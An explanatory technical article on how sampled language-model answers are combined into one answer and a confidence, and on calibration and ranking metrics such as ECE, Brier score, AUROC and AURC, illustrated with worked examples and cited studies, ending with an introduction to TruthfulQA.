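# Accuracy and calibration of sampling-based methods for language model answers

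## How are several sampled answers turned into one answer and a confidence?

Sampling-based methods ask a language model the same question several times and combine the replies into one final answer. Most also give that answer a confidence, which is an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Researchers judge the answers by their accuracy and the confidences by their calibration. Accuracy is the fraction of questions whose final answer is correct when the system answers every question. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers, so about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a model that gets half its questions right and gives every answer 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

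### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and a decoding rule picks the next token (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*). Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question nearly always yields the same answer. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, so the answer varies from run to run. One complete answer drawn this way is a sample.

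Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is by making each token's probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at T = 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measured the effect of temperature on answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Higher temperatures gave more varied and less accurate samples, and the paper's uncertainty measure separated right answers from wrong ones best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Other work uses 0.7 or 1. The choice affects any measure computed from agreement between samples. In the arithmetic above, moving from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises the leading token's share of draws from 60%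 to 78% without any change to the model.

### Counting answers by meaning

The correct answer to "In which year did people first reach the South Pole?" is 1911, when Roald Amundsen's party arrived in December. A model could plausibly answer 1912 instead, when Robert Falcon Scott's party arrived in January, or 1909, when Ernest Shackleton turned back short of the pole. The eight samples below and their scores, which the methods described later need, are invented.

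| Text of the sample | Times drawn | Probability of the whole text | Tokens | Average per token | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1911." | 2 | 0.22 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| "It was in 1911." | 1 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| "14 December 1911." | 1 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| "Amundsen reached it on 14 December 1911." | 1 | 0.02 | 12 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| "1912." | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| "1909." | 1 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

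Of the eight sampled answers, five give 1911, two give 1912 and one gives 1909, but a program that counts identical strings finds a tie, with two for "1911." and two for "1912." A method therefore has to identify which texts give the same answer before it takes a vote.

Matching sampled answers is easy for arithmetic, because a parser can extract the number that follows "The answer is". For free text, Kuhn and colleagues put two samples in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, which they test with a small model trained to classify entailment. They compare each new sample with one member of every existing cluster, then add it to a matching cluster or start a new one. To check the procedure, they labelled 300 generations by hand and found it correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage.

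Clustering can still separate correct answers that differ only in detail. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and another gave only the year. The clustering separated them, and the method flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The same can happen with the South Pole question, since "14 December 1911" entails "1911" but not the reverse. Requiring entailment in both directions splits the group of five into three and two. The vote still returns 1911, but its share falls from 63% to 38%. A clustering error can therefore distort the confidence without affecting the accuracy. The rest of the example keeps the group of five together and uses the count of 5, 2 and 1.

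### What each method returns

| Method | Answer | Confidence attached |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | whichever comes up (1911 in five draws of the eight) | none |
| Sequence likelihood | 1912 | 0.25 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 1911 | 0.72 |
| Majority vote | 1911 | 0.63 |
| Best-of-8, scored by P(True) | 1912 | 0.80 |
| Majority vote, then P(True) on "1911." | 1911 | 0.70 |
| Vote weighted by P(True) | 1911 | 0.64 |
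| Verbalized confidence | 1911 | 0.90, as the model states it |

Sequence likelihood is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ranking by it picks "1912." because the model spreads its probability for 1911 over several wordings and none of them wins alone. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the same effect with the capital of France: "Paris" at 0.5 and "It's Paris" at 0.4 together carry 0.9, which neither string shows. Long answers suffer as well, since every further token multiplies the total by a number below one. The usual repair, length normalization, takes the geometric mean per token:

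p̄(y|x) = [p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|y₁, x) · … · p(y_l|y₁…y_{l−1}, x)]^(1/l)

where x is the question and y an answer of l tokens. In the example this moves the top place from the shortest wrong answer to the longest right one. The result, 0.72, is not the probability of any event, and Kuhn and colleagues remark that the practice has little theoretical justification despite its empirical success.

Majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer among the samples, which is the a that maximizes Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]. The natural confidence is that answer's share of the votes, here 5/8. The winning answer does not need an absolute majority. With the strict clustering above, three votes out of eight would have been enough.

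In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for problems that a model works through step by step. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, PaLM-540B (a Google model of that year) scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples drawn at temperature 0.7. This gain is measured against the greedy answer rather than a random sample, which matters when comparing it with later gains. Weighting each vote by its length-normalized likelihood gave 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally, because the model assigned nearly the same normalized likelihood to all of its solutions.

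That result concerned only accuracy, but Wang and colleagues also plotted vote share against accuracy on GSM8K. They found that the two rose together and proposed low agreement as a sign that the model's answer is unreliable. Such a correlation does not establish calibration, and it can be weak. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports rank correlations between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer that were positive in all twelve settings but never above 0.6.

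Best-of-N draws N samples, scores each one and returns the sample with the highest score. It ignores how often each answer appears, so an answer that came up once can beat one that came up five times. The scorer may be a separate reward model (a model trained to rate answers) or the language model itself. A reward model may output a number such as 3.1, which is good enough for ranking samples but can't be read as the probability that an answer is right.

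When the language model does the scoring, the usual score is P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The model is asked whether a proposed answer to a question is (A) True or (B) False, and the score is the probability it assigns to (A). In that paper, the score was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, with typical values close to 50%, and adding some improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

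P(True) has three rows in the table because it can be used in three ways. As the scorer in best-of-8, it selects 1912, with a confidence of 0.80. After a majority vote, it only supplies a confidence for the winning answer, 1911. It can also weight the votes. The five samples for 1911 sum to 3.40, the two for 1912 to 1.60 and the last to 0.30, so 1911 wins with 64% of the weight. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible form in which each sample's weight is proportional to exp(cᵢ/T), where cᵢ is the sample's confidence and T is a tuning parameter separate from the sampling temperature. A very large T makes all weights equal, which gives the plain majority vote, while a T near zero leaves only the highest-scoring sample, as in best-of-N. Scoring adds little computation, about 20 extra prompt tokens and one generated token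 per sample, compared with hundreds of tokens for the reasoning.

Verbalized confidence is a model's statement, in words or as a percentage, of how sure it is of its answer. The prompt requests this along with the answer, so the method doesn't need the model's internal probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Just Ask for Calibration* on the then-current versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all fine-tuned on human feedback. The stated confidences were typically better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

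Limited access to models has restricted which of these methods researchers could compare. Vote share and verbalized confidence need only the text of the replies, but sequence likelihood and P(True) need token probabilities, which commercial interfaces have sometimes withheld. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had to leave out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for that reason.

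### Choosing an answer and deciding whether to answer

A system may also decline to answer. Xia and colleagues describe the standard rule, which is to return the answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and "I do not know" otherwise. With a threshold of 0.7, majority vote picks 1911, the correct answer, but withholds it because its confidence is only 0.63. Best-of-8 picks 1912, which is wrong, and returns it because its confidence is 0.80.

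Two decisions are at work. The first is which sample to return for this question, and it depends only on how the scores of the eight samples compare with one another. The second is whether to answer this question at all, and it depends on how the score of the chosen answer compares with the scores of answers to other questions. Write the score of answer y to question x as

s(x, y) = a(x) + b(x, y)

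where a(x) is a part common to every answer to that question, such as a general allowance for its difficulty. When the system picks the highest-scoring y for a fixed x, a(x) cancels. Take 0.3 off every P(True) value in the example and best-of-8 still returns 1912. But its confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.50, and the system now abstains. So a change to the scores can transform the second decision without touching the first.

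Many methods use one score both to select the answer and to give its confidence. A majority vote selects the most common answer and uses its share of the samples as the confidence. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the score to decide when to stop sampling. Its variant of best-of-N draws samples one at a time and returns the first whose confidence passes a threshold.

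Ren and colleagues use a hybrid method that chooses an answer and estimates confidence in separate steps. It first lists the candidates as lettered options, asks the model to choose, and takes the letter with the highest probability. Comparing candidates side by side works well for choosing an answer, but the letter's probability is a poor measure of confidence, for two reasons. If several candidates are true, they divide the probability among them, so the chosen answer to an easy question can get a lower probability than the chosen answer to a hard one. And if all the candidates are false, one is still chosen. The method therefore discards this probability and asks the model a separate yes-or-no question about the chosen answer alone, as P(True) does. One version also includes "None of the above" among the options and subtracts its probability from the final confidence.

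Farquhar and colleagues instead take the answer and the uncertainty from separate samples. They treat one sample drawn at temperature 0.1 as the model's answer and compute the uncertainty from ten others drawn at temperature 1. Their measure, semantic entropy, captures how widely those ten samples spread over clusters of meaning: −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) in the simplest version is the share of samples in cluster c. For eight samples split 5, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.90, compared with 0 if all eight agreed and 2.08 if all eight differed. The entropy describes the question rather than the particular answer, so the system would have reported the same 0.90 if the low-temperature sample had been 1912.

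## What do the metrics measure, and how are they related?

The usual metrics all use two numbers for each question. These are cᵢ, the confidence a method attached to its final answer, and zᵢ, which is 1 if the grader (the rule, model or person that marks the answers) accepted the answer and 0 if not. The metrics differ in how they compare the two numbers. An example with three hypothetical methods, each answering ten questions, shows how far the results can diverge.

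| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7, all at confidence 0.7 | 3, all at confidence 0.7 |
| B | 6, all at confidence 0.9 | 4, all at confidence 0.4 |
| C | 9, all at confidence 0.9 | 1, at confidence 0.9 |

Methods A and C each assign the same confidence to every answer. Method B gets the fewest questions right, but all its right answers have higher confidence than any of its wrong ones.

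### Accuracy and expected calibration error

Accuracy is the mean of the marks, acc = (1/n) Σ zᵢ, where n is the number of questions. It is 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.9 for C, and it does not depend on confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

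ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is 0. C's ECE is also 0, because all its answers fall into one bin where both values are 0.9. B's answers fall into two bins. Confidence is 0.9 and accuracy 1.0 in the upper bin, and confidence is 0.4 and accuracy 0 in the lower. B's ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22, the highest of the three, even though all its wrong answers have lower confidence than its correct ones.

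Methods A and C both reach zero ECE by assigning their overall accuracy as the confidence on every question. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this a degenerate case in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, so they report a ranking metric alongside ECE. Assigning confidence this way requires knowing the accuracy in advance, which takes labelled questions similar to those the method will be used on.

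ECE is also never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall averages but not in ECE. For B, the overall gap is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, well below its ECE of 0.22, because B is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in the other. If a method is overconfident in every bin, nothing cancels and the two quantities are equal. For example, an overconfident model that claims about 90% confidence on every question has an ECE of about 0.9 minus its accuracy.

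### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and mark:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for A, 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.07 for B, and 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for C. Lower is better, so B has the best score.

To see why, group the answers that share the same confidence. Let group k hold a fraction wₖ of the answers, with confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ. Inside the group a fraction aₖ of the marks are 1 and the rest are 0, so the mean squared difference is

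aₖ(cₖ − 1)² + (1 − aₖ)cₖ² = (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is the variance of the marks inside the group, which no choice of cₖ can reduce. The best confidence to state for a group is therefore its true accuracy.

The variance of all the marks together is acc(1 − acc). Like any variance, it splits into the average variance within groups and the variance between the group averages:

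acc(1 − acc) = Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ) + Σ wₖ(aₖ − acc)²

Solving this for the within-group part and substituting it into the Brier score gives

Brier = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is a calibration error like ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of taking their absolute values. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and higher resolution improves a method's score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. The identity is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence, but there is a small remainder when bins mix different confidences.

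| Method | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Each of Method B's groups is entirely right or entirely wrong, so its resolution cancels its uncertainty, leaving only miscalibration. A and C have no resolution. They differ only because C is more accurate, so its marks have less variance.

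The uncertainty term is symmetric around an accuracy of one half. A method that got one question in ten right and always stated 10% would have a Brier score of 0.09, the same as C. The score measures how well a method forecasts whether its answers are correct and doesn't directly reward correct answers, so it can't replace accuracy when comparing methods that return different answers.

### AUROC: do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones?

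AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. If a method gave n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones,

AUROC = (1/(n₁n₀)) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(cᵢ > cⱼ) + ½ · 1(cᵢ = cⱼ)]

where i runs over the right answers, j runs over the wrong ones, and 1(…) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. All 24 of B's pairs are in the correct order, which gives 1.0. Every pair in A and C is a tie, which gives 0.5, the value for a random ranking.

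AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sets out this older definition. For a threshold τ, the true-positive rate is the fraction of right answers with confidence of at least τ, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong answers with confidence of at least τ. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as τ falls, and the area under it equals the pairwise probability. Method B's curve passes through the top left corner, where the system has accepted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The curves for A and C have only two points, one where the system accepts no answers and one where it accepts all of them, and the area under the straight line between these points is one half.

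Some papers call AUROC "Calibration-AUC", although it measures ranking, not whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it to ECE and the Brier score for this reason. Models often put verbalized confidence on the wrong scale, and vote share moves in coarse steps (eighths, if there are eight samples), but both may still rank the answers well. The pairs of answers that AUROC compares nearly always come from different questions, so it does not show whether a score ranks correct samples above incorrect ones for the same question. Within-question discrimination (WQD) measures this.

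A model with a typical AUROC can still lose many correct answers when it abstains to reduce errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The paper also simulates a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% through abstention means discarding 52% of the model's correct answers. In the simulation, this loss drops below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95. The exact figures depend on the assumed distribution of confidence, since two methods with the same AUROC can place their worst errors in different parts of the ranking.

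### Accuracy as the system answers fewer questions

For a system that abstains below a confidence threshold (selective prediction), coverage is the fraction of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) writes selective risk as

R = E[ℓ · g] / E[g]

where g is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The denominator is coverage.

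To draw the accuracy–coverage curve, sort the answers from most to least confident and compute the accuracy of the first k, for every k from 1 to n:

acc@k = (1/k) · (z₍₁₎ + z₍₂₎ + … + z₍ₖ₎)

The area under the accuracy–coverage curve, here called Selective-AUC, is the mean of acc@k over all n values of k. AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the mean of 1 − acc@k. The two add up to 1 when they use the same coverage levels, so reporting both adds no information.

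Method B has an accuracy of 1.000 when it answers up to six questions. Every further answer is wrong, so accuracy falls to 0.857, 0.750, 0.667 and 0.600. Mean accuracy over the ten levels is 0.887.

Methods A and C don't order their answers. If ties are broken at random, the first k answers are a random selection from the ten. Each answer is equally likely to be among them, so the expected number of right answers is k · acc and the expected accuracy is acc. This is true at every k, so the expected area, which is the mean over k, also equals the method's accuracy, 0.700 for A and 0.900 for C.

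C thus beats B on area even though its confidence is unrelated to which answers are wrong. The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, and C is accurate enough to make up for its useless ranking. The margin depends on the number of coverage levels, though. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions and a level for each one, B's area rises to 0.906, narrowly above C's. For large n, the highest possible area at a given accuracy is acc − acc · ln(acc), which is also 0.906 at an accuracy of 0.6. Any method that is right more than 91% of the time will therefore beat B on area, on average, even if it ranks its answers at random.

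Excess AURC is meant to separate the two influences. It is the AURC minus the AURC that the same answers would have if all the wrong ones came last. For A, with three errors, this ideal AURC is (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10 = 0.065, so the excess is 0.300 − 0.065 = 0.235. For C, the excess is 0.100 − 0.010 = 0.090. Method B has the ideal order, so its excess is 0.

| Metric | Better | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
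| Accuracy | higher | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| ECE | lower | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Selective-AUC | higher | 0.700 | 0.887 | 0.900 |
| AURC | lower | 0.300 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Excess AURC | lower | 0.235 | 0 | 0.090 |

No method is best in every row. The last row also shows that excess AURC still depends partly on accuracy. A and C have equally uninformative confidence and the same AUROC, but A's excess is more than twice as large because A has more errors that a better ranking could move to the end. For large n, the expected excess of a random ranking is −acc · ln(acc), or about 0.250 at an accuracy of 0.7 and 0.095 at 0.9.

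AURC also gives much more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. A wrong answer in position r lowers accuracy at every level from r onwards, which adds (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/n)/n to the AURC. With ten questions, an error in first place adds 0.293 and an error in last place adds 0.010. Two methods can therefore have the same accuracy and AUROC but different AURCs. Suppose each makes two errors in ten answers, one method in positions 1 and 10 and the other in positions 5 and 6. Both have an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.5, but their AURCs are 0.303 and 0.149.

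*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) treats this weighting as a defect and proposes the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). Its generalized risk divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. Each wrong answer then counts for the fraction of coverage levels at which the system gives it, which equals the fraction of answers ranked below it. Below a randomly chosen wrong answer lie, on average, a fraction 1 − AUROC of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. For large n this gives

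AUGRC = (1 − acc) · [acc · (1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − acc)]

The three methods score 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05, where lower is better. The two methods with errors in different positions now tie. C still beats B, so the new metric corrects the weighting of early errors but still rewards accuracy. Whether confident errors deserve the extra weight AURC gives them depends on how much they harm the user.

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

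Replacing every confidence c with g(c), where g is any strictly increasing function, does not change AUROC. If c₁ is greater than c₂, then g(c₁) is greater than g(c₂), and equal confidences stay equal, so every comparison in the AUROC formula has the same result. The order of the answers also stays the same, so the accuracy–coverage curve, AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC do not change either.

Unlike AUROC, ECE can change under a strictly increasing rescaling, because it depends on the confidence values themselves. Squaring all of A's confidences turns 0.7 into 0.49 and raises its ECE from 0 to 0.21, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. A function that takes 0.9 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 lowers B's ECE from 0.22 to 0 and its Brier score from 0.07 to 0. In the Brier decomposition, a strictly increasing function can change only the reliability term, because resolution and uncertainty depend on the groups and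 their accuracies, which stay the same. Reliability is already 0 for A and C, so no such rescaling can take their Brier scores below 0.21 and 0.09.

Post-hoc calibration uses labelled examples to fit a function that converts raw scores to probabilities. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image encoders, found that such methods cut ECE by 54–77% in six tests, while AUROC changed by about 0.001 on average. One encoder's ECE on a set of eye images fell from 0.150 to 0.034.

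Srey and colleagues did the same for language models with a small neural network that takes only the raw score as input. For the model Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA, the network lowered the ECE of sequence probability from 28.9 to 12.9 percentage points and left AUROC at 83.3%. But the same method worsened the calibration of a different score, computed from the model's unnormalized token scores, raising its ECE from 7.5 to 13.2 points, again without changing AUROC.

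The guarantee holds only for functions that increase throughout, and this network is not constrained to learn one. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known entities, the sequence probability of Qwen-3-4B had an AUROC of 33%, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Fitting the network raised the AUROC to 69%. Reversing the order of the original scores would have given 67%, so most of the improvement needs no new information.

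Srey and colleagues also prove a limit on what a score can achieve. If I is the mutual information between score and correctness (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in nats), then

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2 · acc · (1 − acc)) )

For a model with 50% accuracy and a score that carries 0.01 nats of information about correctness, the right-hand side is 0.14, so AUROC cannot exceed 0.64. Calibrating the score can't make it more informative, because a function of the score alone can't add information about correctness.

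### Do well-calibrated models also rank their answers well?

Methods A and B show that the mathematics does not settle this. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes the same argument with only two answers, and objects that work on semantic uncertainty has mostly reported ranking metrics. Of the 146 papers on predicting correctness in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), 81 reported only ranking metrics. Real models could still tend to do well on both kinds of metric or badly on both, but finding out requires studies that report both.

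The largest such study is by Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models, with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. They used a single prompt to get brief reasoning, an answer, a percentage confidence and suitably hedged wording from each model. From each reply they took three confidences: the length-normalized likelihood, the stated percentage, and a number that a second model assigned to the hedging language. They computed Kendall rank correlations, which measure how often two metrics put a pair of models in the same order. The correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and for hedging language they were "nearly uncorrelated".

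The full results are less uniform than that summary. For stated percentages, models with low ECE mostly had high AUROC. Most models with an ECE below 0.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 or more, while most of those with an ECE above 0.5 had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.62. At the extremes, Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode had an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.778, while Gemma-2B had an ECE of 0.767 and an AUROC of 0.504.

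The weak correlation for hedging language is partly due to how the study scored small models. These models often ignored the requested format or gave no sign of uncertainty, and the judging model tended to assign such replies low confidence. Many of the replies were also wrong, so the models had a good AUROC. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this result came from the overlap between errors and failures to follow instructions, not from intrinsically better uncertainty estimates. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.784, with an accuracy of 27.5% and an ECE of 0.321. The analysis also excluded 17% of replies on average because a program could not extract an answer or a confidence from them.

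In the same study, seven Qwen3 models also answered each question ten times, and the researchers used vote share as the confidence. From the smallest model to the 32-billion-parameter one, vote-share ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.101 and AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.783. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs of models, the model with the lower ECE also had the higher AUROC. Calibration and ranking clearly improved together here, though the result covers only one model family on one benchmark.

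Accuracy probably explains much of that pattern, because it rose from 25% to 72% across the same seven models. When ECE is computed from the models' stated percentages, each model's accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.90 and 0.93. This follows from the inequality for ECE if average stated confidence is about 90% for all seven models and they are overconfident throughout. In that case, differences in their ECEs mostly reflect differences in their error rates.

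Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, reached a similar conclusion about ECE and AUROC with a different design. They tested nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on three reasoning benchmarks: GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, and BBH, which mixes logic, mathematics and common sense. Their confidence score uses the model's attention weights to trace which reasoning tokens led to the answer, and combines those tokens' probabilities. Across models, the Pearson correlation between ECE and AUROC was weak, averaging −0.147. When they instead varied the settings of their own method, the correlation was +0.489, so the settings that ranked answers better tended to be worse calibrated.

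In the same paper, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.760 between ECE and accuracy, which they interpret as more accurate models being worse calibrated. This is hard to accept because, before computing the metrics, they discarded answers until each model had equal numbers of right and wrong ones. If we did this to methods A and C, which are both perfectly calibrated, their accuracy would become 0.5 while their confidence stayed at 0.7 and 0.9. Their ECEs would then be 0.2 and 0.4, so the method that was originally more accurate would look worse calibrated. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

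Both studies support the narrow claim that one cannot infer AUROC from ECE. Neither shows that the correlation is consistently zero, since the result changes with the type of confidence, the set of models and how the data are handled. In one extreme case, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-Mini had a competitive AUROC on multiple-choice questions about medical images but an ECE above 39 percentage points with every confidence method tested.

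Metrics that depend only on ranking agree with one another much more closely. The prediction rejection ratio compares the improvement from rejecting the least confident answers with the improvement a perfect ranking would bring. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) cites rank correlations between this ratio and AUROC of 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.96 on SciQ (science questions) and 0.98 on TriviaQA, and finds nearly perfect overall agreement on its own benchmark. This agreement too is an observed pattern, not a guarantee. Metrics can disagree when they weight early errors differently, as the two methods with errors in different positions showed.

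### An accurate classifier that cannot find its own errors

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides a real counterpart to method C. Six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters assigned each published case report to one of seven diagnostic classes. One of the four baselines was a consistency method that samples the diagnosis repeatedly, treats the frequencies as a probability distribution, and uses the entropy of that distribution as its measure of uncertainty. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each method's entropy detected its own errors.

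| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for detecting errors | Error rate at 80% coverage | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency between samples | 0.767 | 0.584 | 0.211 | 0.153 |
| Verbalized probabilities | 0.536 | 0.695 | 0.401 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between eight prompts | 0.520 | 0.694 | 0.425 | 0.167 |
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.464 | 0.760 | 0.479 | 0.110 |

The consistency method was by far the most accurate baseline, but it was also by far the worst at detecting errors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.495 to 0.644 across the six models, so for at least one of them it detected errors no better than chance. Declining to answer the least certain fifth of cases reduced its error rate only from 23.3% to 21.1%, whereas a perfect ranking of cases by uncertainty would have reduced it to about 4%. Even so, the consistency method would be the best of the four for a clinic that had to answer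 most of its cases. At 80% coverage, it made fewer than half as many errors as the method with the best AUROC, because it made far fewer errors before any cases were declined.

The sampling temperature may be part of the reason. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.2, which makes repeated answers agree more often, including when they are wrong. On a second dataset with one of the models, the consistency method put 77% of cases in its high-confidence group, and only 60% of those were correct. Its error rate on that dataset fluctuated between 14% and 49% over the first half of the coverage range, rather than rising steadily with coverage.

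Sharma and colleagues propose a different approach, in which the model writes synthetic case descriptions for each possible diagnosis and the system compares them with the real case. Their main version had an accuracy of 0.960, an AUROC of 0.923 and an excess AURC of 0.0037. They describe the gap in excess AURC between their methods and the baselines as roughly thirty-fold, and they say this metric removes accuracy by construction. But excess AURC still depends on accuracy, as methods A and C showed. At the average accuracies in this study, a random ranking would have an excess AURC of about 0.04 for the new method and 0.36 for the baseline that uses the probability of the chosen option. The actual excess is about 9% of the random value for the new method, 31% for that baseline and 75% for the consistency method. By this rough estimate, the new method's ranking is about three times better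 than that of the chosen-option baseline.

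## Which methods do best on TruthfulQA, and by which metric?

The clinical classifiers chose among seven fixed diagnoses, so their answers were simple to mark. When a model answers in its own words, a comparison of methods also depends on the grader that marks those answers true or false. In 2023, Ren and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind, testing eight ways of choosing and scoring sampled answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

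### What TruthfulQA asks and how its grader works

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and politics. Examples include whether coughing can stop a heart attack and what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The questions are meant to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. A model that imitates the text better can therefore do worse. The best model in the original tests, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

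Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by drawing several random answers from GPT-3 and dropping any question that it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without this check. The filter removes questions on which GPT-3's samples agree and are right, so agreement is probably a weaker sign of correctness on these 437 questions than on an unfiltered set, at least for GPT-3 and closely related models.

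An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured whether answers were informative. The best GPT-3 setup was both truthful and informative on 21% of questions, compared with 87% for a human participant.

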